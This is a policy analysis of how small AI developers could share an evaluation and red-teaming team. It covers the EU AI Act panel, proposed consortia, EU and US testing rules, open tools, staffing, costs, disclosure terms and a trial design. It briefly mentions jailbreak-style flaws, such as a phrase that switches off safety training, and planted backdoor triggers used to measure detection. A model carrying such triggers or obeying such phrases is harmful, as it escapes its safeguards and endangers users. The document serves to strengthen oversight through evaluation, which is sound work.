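Many of the national authorities that supervise AI under the EU AI Act have few people who can examine an advanced model, much as small medicines regulators have few assessors. Article 68 of the Act therefore creates a panel of scientific experts who must be independent of AI providers, and Article 69 lets member countries call on them. Rules the European Commission adopted in 2025 allow for up to 60 experts.

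Suppose Estonia's authority suspects that an AI system for screening job applicants unfairly rejects older people:

1. The authority asks for help from the panel, for which Estonia may have to pay a fee.
2. The experts examine the evidence and advise the authority.
3. The authority decides whether the company has broken the law and what it must change.
4. The company can challenge the decision in Estonia's courts.

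Estonia uses its own legal power and draws on the experts' knowledge. If the system also posed a serious risk in Latvia, Article 74 would allow the two countries' authorities to propose a joint investigation, with coordination from the EU's AI Office. Each authority would still use its own powers at the end of the investigation.

The panel could have too little time for each country. Its sixty experts amount to just over two for each of the 27 countries, and they also advise the AI Office on the most capable general-purpose models. The fees could discourage the authorities with the smallest budgets, which need the help most. To prevent this, the Act requires the Commission to consider effective access for all countries when it sets the fees.

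It is unclear whether any national authority has yet used the panel in a case or completed a joint investigation. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as the Estonian hiring tool, take effect in stages, so authorities have had little to enforce together. Signs of progress would include the number of requests, how long each took to answer and whether the advice affected a decision. The EU would also need to follow each case through to the national decision, which ZaZiBoNa largely failed to do.

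The panel also works for authorities, not developers. A start-up can't ask it to red-team a model before release, but may benefit if the experts publish their testing methods.

### How far the contrast holds

Some obstacles to pooling have little to do with whether an organisation is public or private. ZaZiBoNa's regulators and Europe's banks both worried about unequal burdens. Private firms can more easily pay the member that does extra work, but they still have to agree on the amount. Zambia's medicines regulator and METR both face a shortage of experts, and contracts cannot quickly increase the number of evaluators.

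The stronger evidence for private pooling also depends heavily on public enforcement. Researchers could measure audit quality because the law requires published accounts and, in the United States, inspections. Police task forces had no equally good measure, so their weaker results may reflect poor measurement as much as any feature of public bodies.

The six cases also differ in what the members had to examine. Fifty banks can share an audit of Amazon's cloud, and several African regulators can share an assessment of one malaria tablet, because the members of each group need the same thing checked. In this respect the banks are more like the medicines regulators than like small audit firms, each of which has its own clients. Small AI developers would have the same advantage if they adapt the same open model, but not if they build different ones.

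Three public and three private cases are too few to separate the effect of legal status from all these other differences. A fairer test would compare public and private organisations that do the same job, such as public and private hospitals that share a team to test the same diagnostic AI. If the private hospitals fixed more of the flaws the team found, differences in budgets or legal duties would be a more convincing explanation.

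## How small AI developers could share an evaluation team

In April 2020, Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed a shared red team for AI companies in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They observed that few developers had expertise in areas such as threat modelling, which means working out who might attack a system, how, and what harm would follow. They thought organisations with enough money should have their own red teams, because AI systems differ so much, but they also suggested a community of professional red-teamers from different organisations, focused on one kind of AI that several of those organisations used.

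Small organisations that shared an evaluation team would split its cost, so one with few resources could use a better red team than it could afford alone, or have one for the first time. The red-teamers would also learn which attacks worked on many companies' systems, and could warn companies that had not joined.

Brundage and colleagues were less sure how broad a subject the group should cover and how it would protect commercial secrets. Competitors in a field such as self-driving cars could learn a lot from one another, but they would worry about giving away their intellectual property. A shared approach might also make everyone test in the same way and give developers a false sense of security. Perhaps for these reasons, the paper formally recommended only that developers run red-team exercises and share good practices and tools, not that they set up a joint team.

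### The 2023 consortium and what followed

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) feared that standards would fall if developers chose their own evaluators. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, they proposed an international body of developers and evaluators that could assign each evaluation to organisations with the right skills, certify those organisations and set the price of the work. The body might also hide the evaluators' identities from the developer, although the researchers admitted that this may be unrealistic in such a close-knit field.

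The plan would have done less for small developers. It divides advanced AI into the most capable systems, called "frontier", and less capable ones that still need rigorous tests, called "fringe". The best evaluators would work only on frontier systems and keep looking for new dangers during training. Developers of fringe systems could use commercial testing platforms and, perhaps eventually, automated evaluations.

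A start-up's model would usually be a fringe system, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues weren't sure how to classify a model adapted from a frontier one. Their order of priority is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but under it most small developers would get tools rather than evaluators.

Other organisations have since taken on parts of both proposals. The largest developers publish guidance through the Frontier Model Forum, government institutes run joint tests, and Singapore matches companies with testers. None of these is a standing team for small developers. Some start-ups may have hired a tester together without announcing it.

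### What the law requires of small developers

A small developer would have a stronger reason to join a pool if the law required outside tests. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to requiring them. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and other experts led the work on its safety chapter, which covers only general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Most small developers don't build such models.

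A small company that does build such a model faces heavy demands. Its evaluators should have qualifications such as a doctorate or three years' experience in a relevant field, and the code gives at least 20 working days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", such as one that has already gone through the full assessment.
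- The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, but failed to appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Neither exception depends on the company's size, but the code says small companies should have simpler ways to comply, such as exemption from some reporting. They can also ask the EU's AI Office for help with outside evaluation, which the Office "may" provide. Signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but the code doesn't oblige them to share either.

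The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator could discourage pooling. A pool would make an evaluator easy to find, so a start-up that hoped to avoid outside testing would be better off without a pool.

The exception for safe models could make a pool more useful. Suppose six start-ups adapt the same open model, which has already passed a full assessment. Each must show that its version creates no materially different danger, scores no higher on suitable benchmarks and has no known feature that makes it materially riskier. A pool could study the original once and run the same benchmarks for all six. The code also requires "sufficient visibility" into matters such as the original's design, abilities and safeguards, which downloading the parameters might not provide. If the original later lost its status as a safe model, all six would have six months to find another reference model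 or accept the full rules.

The rules for small developers are lighter in the United States. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of advanced AI developers. Starting in 2028, the requirement applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. The law firm Akerman estimates that this covers perhaps a dozen companies.

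Akerman describes start-ups as exempt from the law, which is nearly true. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed text, would still require a start-up that trained such a large model to publish basic information about it. The start-up would also have to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours.

California and New York use the same core thresholds but require no audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California's thresholds come from a 2025 law, and the two laws it added in September 2026 regulate auditors. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, one sponsor says the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". Despite that headline, developers don't have to buy an audit, according to Mondaq's *California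 Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

| Rule | Who has duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Signatories of any size whose models pose systemic risk | Evaluation of the model, with two exceptions |
| Illinois law of 2026 | Mainly developers above both thresholds | Yearly audit from 2028 |
| California law of 2025 | Mainly developers above both thresholds | None required |
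| California laws of 2026 | Auditors | Voluntary |

These rules create little direct demand for a pool of small developers. The American audits also check whether a company follows required procedures, which is different from red-teaming its model. The strongest incentive may be a provision in one of California's new laws, under which having had an audit is relevant, though not conclusive, if someone sues a company over harm from its model. A start-up might pay for that protection, but a red-team exercise alone may not qualify as an audit.

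The laws could even make evaluators harder to hire, since some of the richest companies in the field will need competent auditors every year. Demand may grow further. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the computing threshold will rise from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of those models may come from small companies, but Illinois won't require an audit of a company with revenue below $500 million.

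### What open tools can do

If the law doesn't require testing, a small developer will probably compare a shared team with the cheapest alternative, running ready-made software itself. CSET surveyed 23 tools for red-teaming and related evaluation, of which 18 can run tests on a model directly and five only assist testers, for example by generating prompts.

Some tools come with a fixed set of tests. NVIDIA's Garak, for example, focuses on attacks that trick a model into ignoring its instructions. A start-up can run it with little preparation, but it won't reveal unrelated dangers. The tests also become outdated unless somebody adds new attacks, and CSET found that many existing tools have no active developer.

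A more flexible tool, such as the British government's Inspect, runs the tests, but the start-up has to design them, supplying its own questions and writing code for any unusual test. CSET warns that people without technical skills may be limited to whatever the tool's makers have built in.

More than half of the 18 tools that run tests use an AI model to judge the answers. CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable these judgements are, and no tool that explicitly supports human scoring. This is a serious gap because AI judges often disagreed with people in the government institutes' 2025 exercise.

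Open tools suit a start-up that has a capable programmer and wants to check for familiar problems. The cheapest useful pool might consist of one or two people who maintain a common set of tests, check a sample of the AI judges' verdicts by hand and help members interpret the results. Each member could run the tests on its own computers without showing its model to anybody. This would be a good first step because members would find out whether they can cooperate before risking much money or many secrets. But the pool couldn't do the work of a biologist or of a red-teamer who invents new attacks.

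### How many evaluators to share

A shared team saves staff because the developers rarely need it at the same time. Suppose six developers each need four evaluators for one month before every release, and each has a one in 12 chance of releasing a model in any month. Without a shared team, each developer would have to employ four evaluators, or 24 in all, to be sure of testing on time. Release tests would occupy those evaluators for an average of one month a year.

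If the developers choose their release dates independently, the chance of exactly *k* releases in a month is:

P(*k*) = [6! / (*k*! × (6 − *k*)!)] × (1/12)^*k* × (11/12)^(6 − *k*)

This gives a 59.3% chance of no release, 32.4% of one and 7.4% of two, which leaves about 1% for three or more. A pool of eight can test two models at once, so it is overloaded in about 1% of months. The chance of at least one overloaded month in a year is:

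1 − 0.9905¹² ≈ 11%

The same calculation for other sizes shows why eight is a reasonable choice.

| Evaluators in the pool | Releases it can test at once | Overloaded months | Years with an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 8.3% | 65% |
| 8 | 2 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 12 | 3 | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| 24 | 6 | None | None |

The evaluators would also gain experience faster. With six releases a year and four people testing each one, each of the eight evaluators would take part in three tests a year instead of one. Release tests would still take up only a quarter of their time, and they could spend the rest updating tests, checking repairs and helping members between releases.

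The calculation depends on the developers releasing models independently, which they may not do. If all six adapt the same base model, a new version could lead them all to release in the same month. They would then need 24 evaluators again. A pool of eight would take three months to test all six models, and the last two developers would wait two months for their tests to begin.

The pool could shorten the queue by testing the base model once. If half of each four-month workload (four people for one month) concerned the base model, the total would be:

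2 + (6 × 2) = 14 person-months, instead of 24

Eight evaluators could finish this in just under two months. The members could also agree in advance to evaluate the most dangerous models first. They shouldn't discuss their launch dates with one another, because competition law makes that risky, but each could give its date privately to the pool's scheduler.

The comparison with 24 staff also overstates the pool's savings if the six developers had no evaluators to begin with, because the pool would then add eight salaries rather than save 16. In return, each developer would get a four-person test for the cost of one and a third salaries.

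### Who employs the evaluators

Members could staff the team with seconded employees, permanent hires or both. Secondment is quick to start, and seconded staff already understand at least one member's product. But many small developers have no evaluator to lend, and those that do may get little in return, just as large police agencies get little from helping small ones. A seconded tester also eventually returns to one of the companies whose models the pool has tested.

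California's new laws also suggest a staffing problem for pools. According to Mondaq, an auditor can't assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company in the previous 12 months. The rule may not apply to ordinary red-teaming, but a pool would be wise to adopt it. If six members each lent one person, only five of those people could then work on any given member's model.

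Permanent staff would have less reason to favour one member and would still be there when a developer came back with a new version. But members might try to hire them. A pre-passage text of the California bill, in CalMatters' legislative database, forbids auditors to seek or accept a job with a company while taking part in its audit. A pool could put a similar rule in its employment contracts and add a waiting period after the test.

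A small permanent team that brings in outside specialists probably suits start-ups best. OpenAI needed each of its GPT-4 experts for about a week's work at most, so a pool that tests six models a year would have little need for a full-time virologist.

The choice of host affects how independent the team can be:

- A company owned by the members would answer to the people who pay for it, but they might press it for easier tests. The engrossed Illinois text would also prevent it from auditing a member that grew large enough to need an audit, because neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
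- An existing testing firm already has staff and secure computers, so it could start soonest. It might put the pool aside when a larger client called.
- A government institute or university would depend less on the members' fees, but political or academic priorities could change.
- A separate non-profit could give members a minority of seats on its board. It would probably take the longest to set up.

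A non-profit seems the best choice for a permanent team, although a testing firm would be more practical for a one- or two-year trial. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggested that organisations with a conflict of interest could join their consortium without helping to set its standards. A non-profit could similarly let developers use the team but not decide what counts as passing a test.

### Who pays and how

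If each of the eight evaluators costs an illustrative $200,000 a year including overheads, the pool would cost $1.6 million a year.

If members paid for each test, the fee would be about $267,000 at the expected six releases a year. This seems fair, because developers that release more would pay more. But in about one year in seven there would be three or fewer releases, and the pool would earn at most half of what it spent. A start-up short of cash might also skip a test that it had to pay for separately.

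An equal subscription would come to the same $267,000 per member. It would give the pool a steady income and remove members' temptation to skip tests, but a member that released nothing for two years would be paying for its competitors' tests. The members could reduce this problem by basing subscriptions on revenue. Each member should also pay for the computing its own tests use, because that cost varies widely.

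Members that contribute more may expect more influence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where countries pay according to the size of their economies but each has one vote. The largest contributors have sometimes sought more influence, mostly without success. A rule of one vote per member would help the smallest start-ups in a pool, though a large contributor could still threaten to leave.

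A company with five employees may not be able to afford even a reduced subscription, so a pool would probably need a grant or a larger sponsor at the start. The sponsor should not be able to make payment depend on the evaluation results. The Illinois text also forbids this arrangement for audits.

### Keeping secrets apart

The team would need separate files and accounts for each developer. It could also assign different evaluators to direct competitors, but the number of evaluators would limit how many competitors it could separate. For example, eight evaluators could form two groups of four, which is enough to separate two rivals but not six.

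The Illinois text lets developers require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises, and lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions suit an auditor who reads policies, but red-teamers need to keep records of thousands of prompts and answers, so the same limits could slow their work or make it impossible to check.

The pool also needs to keep its test questions secret from its members. A developer that sees them could train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. The EU code forbids signatories from storing or analysing a model's inputs and outputs during an outside test without the evaluators' permission. A pool should include the same term in its contracts, especially if it plans to reuse a test for six developers.

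### Who receives the findings and who decides on release

If a flaw comes from one member's changes to a model, the team can report it to that member alone. Once the member has fixed it, the team can describe the general method of attack to the others without saying where it found the flaw. A flaw in a shared base model is more urgent because it exposes everyone who uses the model.

Computer security offers a useful precedent. Brundage and colleagues describe a common practice in which the finder gives a software maker a limited time to respond before making a flaw public. In 2020 AI developers had no comparable custom. A pool could write its own:

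1. The team finds that a certain Swahili phrase switches off the base model's safety training.
2. On the same day, it tells all six members and the company that made the base model. It does not name the member whose test revealed the flaw.
3. The members and the maker have 60 days to fix it or add a filter.
4. The team then publishes a general description and leaves out any details that would help an attacker.

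The 60 days are only an example. A flaw that attackers are already using would need a faster response, and a method of making weapons should probably stay secret.

The developer should normally decide whether to release a model, because it has to answer to its customers if the model causes harm. Giving the pool a binding veto would protect the public better against a careless member, but it might breach competition law or deter developers from joining. The pool could instead require a member that rejects its advice to write down its reasons and show them to its board. It could also reserve the right to expel a member that repeatedly ignores serious warnings. These measures are weaker than a veto, but they make it harder for a founder to ignore a report.

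Stricter terms should apply to models that a developer plans to release openly, because it can't withdraw them afterwards. The members could agree to wait at least 20 working days after receiving the report before publishing such a model.

### How to run a fair trial

A trial could measure whether a pool finds more flaws by using planted ones, which are faults that researchers deliberately put into copies of models that nobody will release. One copy might give dangerous answers after a code phrase, while another might lack safety training in Bengali. Nobody knows how many real flaws a model has, but researchers know how many they planted:

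detection rate = planted flaws found ÷ planted flaws

Eighteen small developers could take part in three groups of six. All would apply before the trial began, and a random draw would decide when each group joined. Each group would have its own evaluation team of eight, so that the result wouldn't depend on one unusually good or bad team.

| Months | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
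| 1–6 | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| 7–12 | In a pool | Alone | Alone |
| 13–18 | In a pool | In a pool | Alone |
| 19–24 | In a pool | In a pool | In a pool |

Developers would join the pool at staggered times, in random order. In each period, every developer would have the same amount of time to test a copy of its own model containing ten new planted flaws. Those still waiting to join would serve as a comparison group, and everyone would eventually get a place. The random order keeps eagerness from determining who joins first. Because all the developers would be volunteers, the result would apply only to developers willing to join a pool.

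Suppose Group A finds 30% of planted flaws before joining the pool and 55% after. If groups still waiting to join improve from 30% to 40% over the same months, the pool accounts for 15 points of Group A's 25-point gain.

Six developers would be too few to measure an effect of that size reliably. Group A has 60 planted flaws in each period, but these don't count as 60 independent tests, because a developer that finds one flaw is more likely to find the others. Statisticians correct for this with a "design effect":

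design effect = 1 + (flaws per developer − 1) × correlation

With ten flaws and a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 60 flaws are worth about 32 independent ones. At a detection rate of 50%, the margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 32) ≈ 0.17

The margin of error is 17 percentage points either way, which is larger than the effect. It falls to about ten points for all 18 developers together, so the researchers would have to combine the results from all groups and periods. The correlation could also be higher once six developers use the same team.

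The developers still waiting to join should also receive some help. A start-up without evaluators may find almost none of the planted flaws, so nearly any help would look effective compared with none. The researchers could give half of the waiting developers a set of open tools and the other half the cost of a place in the pool. If the pool did better than the tools but no better than the money, small developers would mainly need funding, and organising a pool would be hard to justify.

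Some copies should contain no planted flaws. Otherwise a team could score well by reporting everything that looked slightly suspicious, and its members would waste weeks on false alarms. The people who plant the flaws should work separately from the pools and include some flaws that the standard tests don't cover. If all three teams missed the same flaws, they would probably share a weakness that hiring more evaluators wouldn't fix.

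Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, so the researchers should model some of the planted flaws on real flaws that earlier testers missed. They should also record how long each developer waited for a test and how many of the reported flaws it had fixed 90 days later.

At the end, each developer could test one more copy without the pool's help. If a developer found no more flaws than before joining, it would have gained access to evaluators without learning to do the work itself. Access alone may be enough for a start-up that can keep using the pool.
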